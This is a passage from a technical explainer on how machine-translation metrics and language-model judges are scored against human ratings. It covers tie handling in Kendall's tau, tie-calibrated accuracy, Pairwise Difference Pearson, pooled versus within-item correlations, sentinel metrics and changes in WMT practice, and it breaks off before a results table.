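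$\tau_a$ and $\tau_{14}$ are safe from both tricks in the example, because under them a tie has the same expected value as ordering the pair at random. They are safe only because they give no credit for ties that match the humans' own. If an evaluator correctly gives two flawless translations the same score and its developer then adds random noise to separate them, neither statistic changes.

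## Pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties

None of the six versions of Kendall's $\tau$ gives an evaluator full credit for recognizing that two outputs are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simpler statistic that does. It is the share of all pairs on which the evaluator and the humans agree, and agreeing that two outputs are equal counts as much as agreeing on which one is better:

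$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

For each pair, the evaluator in effect gives one of three answers (first better, second better, equal), which is either right or wrong. In the six-output example, $m_1$ swapped the top two outputs but matched all six human ties, so it gets 14/15, or 0.93. $m_2$ ordered the other nine pairs correctly but ranked one output above the other in all six ties, so it gets 9/15, or 0.60. The denominator is the total number of pairs and can't be zero, so no passage drops out of the average.

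The formula penalizes all mistakes equally, which is debatable. When the humans had a preference, reversing it is no worse than calling the pair a tie. An evaluator therefore does best by giving the most probable of the three answers, whereas a tie was the safe answer in the version that Macháček and Bojar rejected in 2014. For example, an evaluator that gives "equal" a probability of 0.4, "first better" 0.35 and "second better" 0.25 should answer "equal".

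A single accuracy figure can hide an evaluator that is good at spotting ties and bad at ordering, or the reverse. Deutsch and colleagues therefore split it into four rates:

| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for ties | $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_m)$ | Of the pairs the evaluator tied, the share the humans also tied |
| Recall for ties | $T_{hm}/(T_{hm}+T_h)$ | Of the pairs the humans tied, the share the evaluator also tied |
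| Precision for ranked pairs | $C/(C+D+T_h)$ | Of the pairs the evaluator ordered, the share it ordered as the humans did |
| Recall for ranked pairs | $C/(C+D+T_m)$ | Of the pairs the humans ordered, the share the evaluator ordered the same way |

The $F_1$ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the English–German data from 2022, COMET-22 had a much higher $F_1$ for ties than for ranked pairs at almost every setting that Deutsch and colleagues tried. Part of this gap comes from the base rate, since experts tied 53% of those pairs. An evaluator that called every pair a tie would have a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 1 for ties, which gives an $F_1$ of about 0.7.

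### Tie calibration

Three-way accuracy penalizes evaluators that output decimals. Metric-X, for example, almost never ties, so it was almost certain to be wrong on any English–German pair that the experts tied. Its raw accuracy was 0.325, far below the dummy evaluator's 0.534.

The remedy is tie calibration, which looks for a threshold $\epsilon$ and treats any two scores that differ by no more than $\epsilon$ as equal. The search works like this:

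1. Compute the difference between the evaluator's two scores for every pair of translations of the same passage.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of this difference. Each distinct difference is a candidate threshold.
3. Starting from zero, raise the threshold to the next candidate, turn the pairs it now covers into ties, and recompute the accuracy.
4. Keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

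Each evaluator gets one threshold for the whole dataset, but a single passage is enough to show how the search works. Suppose experts score four translations A, B, C and D as 0, 0, −1 and −5, and an evaluator scores them 0.90, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.84. The evaluator ranks C and D in the wrong order, and it scores A higher than B although the experts found both flawless.

| Threshold | Pair that becomes a tie | Effect | Accuracy |
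|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 0.02 | A and B | now matches the human tie | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 0.03 | C and D | wrong order becomes wrong tie | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 0.04 | B and D | correct order lost | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| 0.06 | A and D | correct order lost | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 0.07 | B and C | correct order lost | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.09 | A and C | correct order lost | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The best accuracy is 0.83, with a threshold of 0.02 or 0.03. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 turns the reversed pair into a tie, which doesn't improve accuracy because the humans did prefer C to D. The same change would raise $\tau_{13}$ from 0.6 to a perfect 1, because $\tau_{13}$ ignores ties. For this reason, Deutsch and colleagues warn against combining tie calibration with a formula that handles ties badly.

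Sorting the pairs takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ translations. This is manageable for the 120,000 within-passage pairs in the English–German data. Comparing translations of different passages as well raises the number of pairs to 169 million, but a sample is enough. In 30 trials with 10% of the pairs, the threshold was off by at most 0.0025 and the accuracy by at most 0.00005.

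Calibrated ties make sense for comparing one translation with another, but they can't sort a list. With a threshold of 0.04 in the example, A ties with B and B ties with D, yet A beats D. The procedure also assumes that a given difference in score means the same thing everywhere on the evaluator's scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and got similar results.

The added ties are spread unevenly over the scale. For Metric-X on Chinese–English, they fell mostly on pairs in which both translations had high scores, so the threshold mainly identified pairs of flawless translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding the score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating the remaining pairs.

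### What calibration does to the ranking

These are the English–German results before and after calibration, with ranks among 18 evaluators in brackets:

| | Raw accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) | 0 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) | 4 |
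| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 0.509 (5) | 0.545 (15) | 15 |
| Same score for everything | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) | 0 |

Without calibration, the dummy ranks fourth, ahead of the two evaluators that won the official 2022 comparison. Calibration puts it last, but the scores are close, with all 18 evaluators between 0.534 and 0.605.

No evaluator can score below the dummy, because the search can always choose a threshold so large that everything ties. An evaluator called REUSE, for example, ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, with a $\tau_b$ of −0.074, and still got 0.534. Readers can therefore learn very little from a calibrated accuracy of 0.55 unless they also know the share of human ties. On English–Russian, where the experts tied fewer pairs, the dummy gets 0.444 and Metric-X 0.606, so almost the same accuracy there reflects a much larger advantage over having no information.

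### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Tie calibration uses the same human ratings to choose each evaluator's threshold and then to rank the evaluators. In 2024 Perrella and colleagues objected that this favors evaluators with continuous scores. An evaluator like Metric-X offers thousands of thresholds, and the search picks the one that best fits the test data. MaTESe, which Perrella had helped to develop, already has coarse scores, so the search has little to adjust. Its accuracy was 0.582 both before and after calibration, and it fell from first place to fourth as the others gained.

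Deutsch and colleagues defended the practice when they proposed it. They regard the threshold as a hidden quantity that must be estimated before a comparison is possible, not as a prediction the evaluator should be tested on. They also cite a precedent in speech translation, where researchers have scored systems using the sentence boundaries that give the best result. They concede that they know of no way to prove that their method is fairer.

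The objection matters less if a threshold chosen on other data would have worked nearly as well. Deutsch and colleagues checked this for BLEURT-20, a trained metric with decimal scores, using expert ratings from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, the best threshold differed by 0.03 between the two years, and using the wrong year's threshold changed the accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese–English, neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data. The best threshold for 2021 was close to zero because there was almost never a reason to declare a tie, while the 2022 data required a larger one. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the thresholds differed because the share of pairs that human raters scored as tied rose from 23% to 41%.

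Even the 2% matters in so narrow a ranking. If COMET-22 lost 2% of its accuracy, it would fall from 0.594 to 0.582, level with MaTESe. Metric-X would fall to 0.593 and still be first. The main problem is that the best threshold depends on how common ties are in the test data. Overfitting in the usual sense is unlikely to matter as much, since the search fits one number to 120,000 pairs. Calibration gives evaluators with decimal scores information about ties after the fact, while MaTESe's developers had to build their ties in beforehand. Someone applying a threshold to new translations is in the same position as those developers, so a threshold fixed on earlier data is a more realistic test for that user.

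For a related task, WMT (2026) asked entrants to submit, along with their scores, the threshold above which a translation counts as error-free. The organizers then check the resulting yes-or-no labels against the human annotations, which were not complete until after the submission deadline.

### What the shared tasks use now

WMT used calibrated accuracy for individual translations in both 2024 and 2025, computing it within each passage and then averaging. chrF beat GPT-4.1 on this measure in 2025 and shared the top three places with two other simple baselines, YiSi-1 and BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues called the outcome surprising and said it needed further analysis.

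By then one of the inventors of the statistic had published a criticism of it. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, object that accuracy ignores how large a difference is. Missing a difference of one minor error costs as much as missing the difference between a good translation and a useless one. They propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the differences between scores for the same passage and correlates the human differences with the evaluator's. If $\Delta h$ and $\Delta m$ are the human and evaluator differences for a pair, then

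$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h \, \Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2 \; \sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

where each sum runs over all pairs in all passages. This is Pearson's formula without the averages, which are zero because every pair enters once in each order.

PDP needs no threshold. When humans rate a pair as tied, $\Delta h$ is zero and the numerator doesn't change, but any difference in the evaluator's scores makes the denominator larger. An evaluator that gives two flawless translations 0.91 and 0.92 therefore loses almost nothing, while one that gives them 0.50 and 0.92 loses a lot. An evaluator that scores everything the same gets 0 by convention, instead of a score equal to the share of pairs that humans tied.

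Calibrated accuracy and PDP differ clearly at the bottom of the ranking. On WMT's English–German data from 2024, an evaluator that gave all translations of a passage the same score had a calibrated accuracy of 0.429, and BLEU had 0.431. Their PDP scores were 0 and 0.151. Dilanni and Deutsch also treated new expert annotations of the 2023 data as if they came from an evaluator, assuming that a good statistic should place them at the top. On English–German, two such sets ranked first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under calibrated accuracy.

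To see what each statistic rewards, they built an artificial evaluator for each category of translation error that found every error in that category and no others. An evaluator's calibrated accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors in its category (Spearman correlation of 0.66) than with their severity (0.30). Its PDP correlated more strongly with severity (0.74) than with number (0.40).

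Like every version of Pearson, PDP gives large differences disproportionate weight, because its sums contain products and squares. A pair that differs by 25 points contributes 625 times as much to $\sum(\Delta h)^2$ as a pair that differs by one. Dilanni and Deutsch found PDP robust to random noise but sensitive to a single extreme score. PDP also reverses the result that motivated three-way accuracy. On the six outputs from the earlier example, PDP is 0.71 for $m_1$ and 0.83 for $m_2$, so it ranks $m_2$ higher, while accuracy puts $m_2$ far behind. This happens because swapping the top two outputs lowers PDP for $m_1$ more than six invented differences lower it for $m_2$.

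WMT switched to PDP in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the official results for eight language pairs. It describes the statistic as "screen-based", presumably because it compares only translations that an annotator saw on the same screen, where annotators rated three at a time. Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted as a judge, had a PDP of 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735. COMET-22 had 0.610, chrF 0.601 and BERTScore 0.496. Tencent calculated 0.744 for its own judge, which also runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Hy-MT3* concludes that all evaluators based on language models clearly outperform the conventional metrics, but in its table gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3 70B, had only 0.510, below COMET-22 and chrF.

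chrF and BERTScore fell from the top of the ranking for individual translations to well below the best judges in a single year. The statistic changed, but so did the languages, the rating procedure and the judges. The 2024 English–German data, for which Dilanni and Deutsch computed both statistics, suggest that changing the statistic alone would not have caused the drop. There chrF ranked 22nd of 26 by calibrated accuracy and 21st by PDP, and BERTScore ranked 18th and 15th. That year's GEMBA judge was well ahead of both, ranking seventh and ninth. The success of the simple baselines in 2025 probably had more to do with that year's data or judges than with the treatment of ties.

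Other researchers have not followed WMT. *TQLite* (2026), which trains a small model to evaluate translations in real time, still reports calibrated accuracy and avoids correlations because they are sensitive to outliers and small samples. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a yearly conference on speech translation, uses the older $\tau_b$ for individual translations in 2026 and soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) explains that the track computes $\tau_b$ for each source segment and averages the results, the same procedure that let MaTESe's hardest passages drop out in 2022. The human scores at IWSLT run from 0 to 100, so exact ties should be rarer than with MQM and the damage smaller, but an entrant whose evaluator outputs coarse scores could still benefit.

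### Judges that may answer "tie"

The same choices come up when a language-model judge compares two responses and may answer A, B or "tie". The judge gives only a verdict, with no scores to calibrate, so the researcher has to decide directly how much credit a tie gets.

Suppose humans compare 100 pairs of responses, prefer one response in 70 pairs and call the other 30 ties. Judge P never answers "tie". Judge Q answers "tie" for 40 pairs, 24 of which the humans also called ties.

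| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs the humans decided: right | 52 | 42 |
| 70 pairs the humans decided: wrong | 18 | 12 |
| 70 pairs the humans decided: tie | 0 | 16 |
| 30 pairs the humans tied: tie | 0 | 24 |
| 30 pairs the humans tied: picks a side | 30 | 6 |

Four reasonable ways of computing agreement give two different winners:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair that the humans or the judge tied | 52/70 = **74.3%** | 42/54 = **77.8%** |
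| Three-way accuracy on all 100 pairs | 52/100 = **52.0%** | 66/100 = **66.0%** |
| Human-decided pairs, a tie earns half credit | 52/70 = **74.3%** | 50/70 = **71.4%** |
| Human-decided pairs, a tie earns nothing | 52/70 = **74.3%** | 42/70 = **60.0%** |

When ties are dropped, Q leads, but on a smaller set of pairs. Q answered "tie" on 16 of the decided pairs, which were probably among the harder ones, while P had to pick a side on all 70. If Q had guessed on those 16, it would have gotten about eight right, and its expected accuracy would have been 71.4%, the same as in the half-credit row. Q overtakes P on the decided pairs only if a tie earns more than 0.625 (10/16) of the credit for a correct answer.

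Q's lead in three-way accuracy is more justified, since Q recognized 80% of the human ties and P recognized none. But the lead depends on the share of ties in the dataset. If each judge kept its success rates on decided and tied pairs, P would overtake Q once human ties fell below about 15% of the pairs. Two teams could therefore test the same judges correctly and report opposite winners because their datasets had different shares of ties.

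Which row to use depends on what happens after a tie. If a developer has to ship one of the two responses, half credit is appropriate because it is the expected score when a coin toss breaks the tie. If a tie sends the pair to a human reviewer, dropping ties is reasonable as long as the developer also reports how many pairs the reviewer will get. Three-way accuracy is useful for checking whether a new model is noticeably different from the old one. Counting ties as errors makes most sense when the dataset guarantees that one response is better. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* counts ties as errors on test sets that pair each correct translation with an incorrect one.

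Published agreement figures change a good deal depending on whether ties are included. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones about 66% of the time with ties and 85% without them. For two humans, the figures were 63% and 81%. The higher pair of numbers became the usual evidence that a language model could stand in for a human rater. Some of the gap comes from chance agreement, because a judge that answers at random agrees a third of the time with three possible answers and half the time with two. Zheng and colleagues also recorded a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two responses switched places, so leaving out ties removed the comparisons on which it was least consistent.

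Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) looked at where a judge's ties come from. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* studied the common practice of telling a judge to ignore superficial features, in this case citations and source labels. The researchers made pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed sources. The right verdict is a tie, but with a plain prompt GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons on one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. The researchers then tried increasingly strict prompts, the last of which told the judge when it had to declare a tie.

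They also made 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Two human annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. A tie on these pairs is a mistake, and the judges gave more ties as the prompts became stricter, even before the strictest one. The judges remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test on clear-cut cases would not have revealed the problem.

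A stricter prompt moves pairs from $T_h$ to $T_{hm}$, which is an improvement, and from $C$ to $T_m$, which is a loss. Agreement without ties misses both changes. With the strictest prompt, the commercial judges never chose the worse answer with citations, so every verdict on the 100 pairs would have been for the better answer, and agreement without ties would have been 100% however few verdicts were left.

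Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties on equivalent answers, ties on pairs that humans also find too close to call, and ties where the judge misses a real difference. A third set of 100 pairs covers the close calls. In each pair, one answer was slightly more specific, but both annotators preferred it in only one of the 100, so a judge that answers "tie" there behaves much as people do. The three cases look the same in a judge's output, and only human labels that allow ties can separate them. If annotators had to pick a side, all three would count as errors.

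Zhao and colleagues avoided the loss of real differences by having the judge first rewrite both answers without citations and then compare the rewritten versions. Its preference for the better answer returned to between 96.5% and 100%, but each comparison required a second call to the model.

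## Pooling all scores or comparing within one item

A researcher has to decide which outputs to compare before applying a rule about ties. A correlation can include scores for both a translated weather report and a translated court ruling, but hardly anyone needs an evaluator to choose between them. On WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, a GPT-4-based judge ranks seventh when Pearson's correlation includes such comparisons, but shares first place when the correlation covers only translations of the same passage.

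### Four groupings

Let $c$ be any correlation coefficient. In the grid of $N$ systems and $M$ items, $h_{\cdot j}$ denotes the $N$ human scores on item $j$, $h_{i\cdot}$ denotes the $M$ human scores of system $i$, and a bar denotes an average. The evaluator's scores $m$ use the same notation.

| Grouping | Formula | What the evaluator has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $c(h, m)$ over all $N \times M$ outputs | The quality of any output relative to any other |
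| Within-item | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j c(h_{\cdot j}, m_{\cdot j})$ | Which system did better on a given item |
| Within-system | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c(h_{i\cdot}, m_{i\cdot})$ | On which items a given system did better |
| System-level | $c(\bar h_{i\cdot}, \bar m_{i\cdot})$ over the $N$ systems | Which system is better on average |

The names vary between papers. Deutsch and colleagues call the within-item version "group-by-item", while Gao, Hu and colleagues call the within-system version "item level". A reader who finds an "item-level correlation" in a paper therefore has to check the formula.

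For years, WMT's raters only ranked translations of the same sentence against each other, so pooling was not possible. Once raters began to score each translation separately, any two translations in the dataset could be compared. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) report in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that WMT's organizers pooled all scores in 2021, arguing that the other groupings gave only a partial view. In 2022 the organizers used all three groupings for individual translations, and in 2023 they went back to pooling for Pearson's correlation.

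### A judge that gets every comparison wrong and still wins

Suppose three systems respond to two items, and two judges score the outputs:

| | Item 1: systems 1, 2, 3 | Item 2: systems 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Judge A | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Judge B | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

Judge A reverses the human order on both items. Judge B gets both orders right but gives no sign that the outputs for item 1 are much better than those for item 2. Pearson's correlation gives these results:

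| | Pooled | Within-item | Within-system | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.86 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Judge B | 0.26 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

(Judge B gives each system the same score on both items, so its within-system correlation would require dividing by zero.)

The numerator of the pooled correlation shows where A's 0.86 comes from. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h)(m_{ij}-\bar m) = N\sum_j(\bar h_{\cdot j}-\bar h)(\bar m_{\cdot j}-\bar m) + \sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h_{\cdot j})(m_{ij}-\bar m_{\cdot j})$$

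The first part measures whether the evaluator and humans agree on which items got better outputs overall. The second measures whether they agree on which outputs are better within each item. The two parts are 54 and −4 for judge A, and 0 and 4 for judge B. A's errors within items hardly affect its total because the humans' scores differ far more between items than within them.

This also means that the result depends on which items are in the test. Suppose the two items were closer in quality, with the humans' and judge A's scores for item 2 raised by the same amount and everything else left alone:

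| Gap between the two items' average scores | Judge A, pooled | Judge B, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points (as above) | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 1 point | −0.45 | 0.85 |

Neither judge has become better or worse at comparing two responses to the same item, but the pooled ranking has reversed. A researcher can raise a pooled correlation by choosing more varied test material. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns of this effect in its own results. It compared language-model judges with human raters on 300 responses, chosen so that low, middling and high judge scores were all well represented. Even with this wider range, correlations over single responses ran only from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised agreement substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness.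 How reliable the judges appear therefore depends on which figure is reported.

### The case for pooling

Gao, Hu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the groupings. They applied their 12 measures, which pair each grouping with Pearson, Spearman or Kendall ($\tau_b$), to six datasets covering summarization, translation, story generation, dialogue and the conversion of structured data into text. They split the datasets by the aspect of quality that people had rated, which gave 30 test sets. The 32 evaluators were 14 metrics and 18 judges. Each judge combined one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o) with one of three rating scales and one of two ways of sampling the answers.

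On SummEval, no two measures ranked the evaluators alike, and changing the grouping altered the rankings more than changing only the coefficient. The other datasets gave similar results. A paper that specifies "Spearman" but not the grouping therefore omits the more important choice.

They ran two tests to find out which measure works best. The first tested how well a measure separates evaluators. For each pair of evaluators, they randomly swapped the two sets of scores, output by output, 1,000 times, and counted how often the difference in correlation was larger than the real one. This gives a p-value for each pair, and a low average over all pairs means the measure usually finds a clear difference. The second tested stability. They split the items into random halves, ranked the evaluators on each half, and computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings, averaged over 1,000 splits. Each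 cell below gives the average p-value (lower is better), then the stability (higher is better).

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |
| Within-item | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| Within-system | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |
| System-level | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |

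Pooled Pearson came first on both tests, although it was barely more stable than within-item Pearson. Some of its advantage probably comes from sample size. On SummEval, pooling gives one correlation over 1,600 summaries, while the within-item version averages 100 correlations over 16 summaries each. Several of the other datasets have only five or six systems, which makes each within-item correlation very noisy.

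Gao, Hu and colleagues also tested how the measures respond when a judge scores more finely. They had judges such as GPT-4 Turbo rate each output up to ten times and averaged the ratings, which allowed more distinct scores. They expected agreement with people to rise, at least until the judge's scores were as fine as the human ones, which can take 13 values on SummEval. Agreement rose under six of the 12 measures but barely changed under the other six, which use Kendall's $\tau$, system-level grouping or both. They count this against those six, and pooled Pearson again does well.

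A measure can do well on these tests of discriminating power and stability without measuring the right thing. Ranking evaluators alphabetically would give a stability of 1, because both halves of the data would produce the same list. In the example with two judges, adding more items of the same kind would make A's lead over B more stable and more statistically significant. So it matters where pooled Pearson's discriminating power comes from, which the tests by Gao, Hu and colleagues can't show.

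### Evaluators that never read the translation

Perrella and colleagues looked for the answer by building evaluators that should fail. They took XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and trained three versions of it to predict the human scores that WMT had collected from 2017 to 2022. They call these sentinel metrics, and each lacks information that an evaluator needs:

- The source-only sentinel gets the original text but no translation.
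- The reference-only sentinel gets the human reference translation but not the translation it has to score.
- The candidate-only sentinel gets the translation to be scored, with neither the original nor a reference. It can pick up bad grammar, but it has no way to check whether the meaning is right.

The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a passage the same score, so they can learn only which kinds of passages tend to get low scores. A passage full of names may be harder to translate, for instance, so an evaluator that marks down translations with many names will agree with people more often than chance when comparing translations of different passages. This doesn't help it rank translations of the same passage, since they should all contain about the same names.

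The table gives Pearson correlations on the Chinese–English data from WMT 2023, with ranks in brackets. Evaluators can share a rank if their results don't differ significantly, so the lowest rank is 24 in the pooled and within-system columns but 14 in the within-item column.

| | Pooled | Within-item | Within-system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained) | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) | 0.610 (1) |
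| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) | 0.578 (2) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) | 0.561 (3) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14) | 0.525 (4) |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 judge) | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) | 0.378 (9) |
| COMET (trained) | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) | 0.345 (12) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) | 0.020 (22) |

With pooled scores, a sentinel program that isn't given the translation ranks above a GPT-4 judge that is. The sentinels do even better when scores are compared within each system, because all of those comparisons are between different passages. When scores are compared within each item, the source-only and reference-only sentinels rank at the bottom and the GPT-4 judge ranks at the top. Kendall's $\tau$ gives the same pattern, so the use of Pearson correlation doesn't explain it.

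Perrella and colleagues suggest that the judge loses under pooling because it wasn't trained on human scores, so it had less opportunity than the trained evaluators to learn which passages tend to score low. Four of the trained evaluators beat the source-only sentinel, and their scores correlate more strongly with the sentinel's scores (0.69 to 0.75) than with the human scores (0.625 to 0.65).

This is suggestive, but part of the resemblance must come from the sentinels' design. They are the same type of model as these evaluators and were trained on largely the same data, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores for long translations are more direct evidence. It almost never scored a translation of over 400 characters above 0.9, although the annotators judged many of these perfect or nearly perfect. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so scoring them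 lower improves a pooled correlation but penalizes good long translations.

The within-item results also explain why an evaluator called prismSrc had a moderate pooled correlation in 2023 yet tended to rank whole systems in the wrong order. Its correlation on Chinese–English is 0.223 with pooling but only 0.078 within items. Most of its apparent skill was in telling passages apart, which doesn't help in comparing systems that translated the same passages.

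### When comparisons across items are useful

Item difficulty is a useful signal for some purposes. A publisher with 10,000 machine-translated passages and time to check 500 needs to know which passages are likely to be bad, and the difficulty of the original helps predict that. Perrella and colleagues concede that within-item correlation doesn't test this ability and that a meta-evaluation should. But the pooled correlation then needs a baseline. On the Chinese–English data, COMET reaches 0.396, while the source-only sentinel, which scores translations from the source text alone, reaches 0.540. The publisher might do better with the sentinel, at least on material similar to its training data.

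For most other uses, everything being compared is scored on the same items. A developer who compares two systems runs both on the same test set, and one who generates several translations and keeps the best chooses among translations of one passage. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, cite these two uses as the reason WMT dropped Pearson's correlation in 2024. They kept one statistic for whole systems and, for individual translations, the tie-calibrated accuracy computed within each passage. In that year's official ranking, the source-only and reference-only sentinels came last, but the candidate-only sentinel came 12th of 26, ahead of established baselines such as BERTScore and CometKiwi. Restricting comparisons to one item therefore did not push all three sentinels to the bottom.

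Within-item correlation has weaknesses of its own. Each coefficient rests on as many points as there are systems. In the extreme case of two systems, Pearson can only be 1, −1 or undefined for any item. Averaging also gives every item the same weight, however small the differences in it. Suppose an annotator and an evaluator score three translations of two passages:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
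| Human scores | 0, −5, −25 | 0, 0, −0.1 |
| Evaluator's scores | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Pearson | 0.996 | −1 |

On the first passage, the evaluator correctly distinguishes between a flawless translation, one with a major error, and one too garbled to analyze. On the second, it misses a misplaced comma. The two correlations average about zero, which makes the evaluator look useless.

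### Pairwise Difference Pearson as a compromise

Dilanni and Deutsch designed PDP, the correlation of score differences that WMT adopted in 2026, to avoid both problems. They prove in an appendix that the Pearson correlation between two lists of scores is the same as the correlation between the differences for all pairs of scores within each list. Pooled Pearson is therefore a correlation of differences, most of which are between translations of different passages. PDP removes the differences between translations of different passages and puts the remaining ones into a single correlation, instead of averaging a separate correlation for each passage.

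The same algebra gives a shorter way to compute it. If every item has the same number of outputs, PDP is what pooled Pearson becomes once each item's average has been subtracted from its scores:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h_{\cdot j})(m_{ij}-\bar m_{\cdot j})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar h_{\cdot j})^2 \; \sum_{i,j}(m_{ij}-\bar m_{\cdot j})^2}}$$

The numerator is the within-item part of the earlier decomposition. Judge A gets −1 and judge B gets 1. In the comma example, PDP is 0.99 because the second passage contributes almost nothing to the sums.

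On the English–German data from WMT 2024, Dilanni and Deutsch ranked 26 evaluators, including the three sentinels, by four statistics. This is a selection, with ranks in brackets:

| | Pooled Pearson | Within-item Pearson | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.437 (2) | 0.419 (1) | 0.542 (1) | 0.393 (3) |
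| XCOMET-QE | 0.428 (3) | 0.355 (8) | 0.520 (5) | 0.397 (2) |
| MetaMetrics-MT-QE | 0.357 (5) | 0.221 (19) | 0.497 (9) | 0.321 (8) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| GEMBA-ESA (judge) | 0.282 (12) | 0.361 (7) | 0.507 (7) | 0.319 (9) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
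| Reference-only sentinel | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| chrF | 0.142 (25) | 0.220 (20) | 0.431 (22) | 0.192 (21) |

Pooled Pearson puts the source-only and reference-only sentinels in the middle of the ranking, though each gives every translation of a passage the same score. The other three statistics put them last. The candidate-only sentinel is a harder test for the statistics because its scores vary within a passage. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranks it sixth, ahead of the judge and COMET-22, and only PDP places it in the lower half.

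Dilanni and Deutsch think this sentinel catches many fluency errors, which are frequent but carry small penalties under MQM. Their artificial one-category evaluators showed that calibrated accuracy rewards finding numerous errors, while PDP rewards finding severe ones. For example, annotators marked 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of only 0.14 points. An evaluator that found all of these and nothing else would have a calibrated accuracy of 0.526, level with fourth place among the real evaluators, but a PDP of 0.038.

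On the Japanese–Chinese data, the candidate-only sentinel drops from 12th under calibrated accuracy to 21st under PDP, but on English–Spanish it rises from 10th to 7th. Dilanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable. So many translations there had perfect human scores that the calibrated accuracies of all 26 evaluators lie between 0.680 and 0.689. But that undermines the accuracy ranking more than the PDP ranking, and 7th under PDP is still too high for an evaluator that can't check the meaning.

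PDP and within-item Pearson can also disagree sharply, even though both use the same comparisons. On the 2023 English–German data, the evaluator mbr-metricx-qe ranks first under within-item Pearson and 15th under PDP. Within-item Pearson rescales the scores for each passage separately, while PDP requires a difference of 0.1 to mean about the same in every passage. An evaluator with an inconsistent scale therefore scores poorly under PDP even if it orders the translations of every passage well. This penalty is fair if somebody will interpret the size of the score differences, but irrelevant if the evaluator only has to pick the best translation.

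### Tests with human scores and added noise

Nobody knows the true ranking of the evaluators, so Dilanni and Deutsch looked for indirect evidence. Their test with two new rounds of expert annotations, which took the top two places for English–German under PDP, is less one-sided when it covers all four statistics and both language pairs. These are the ranks among 34 entries:

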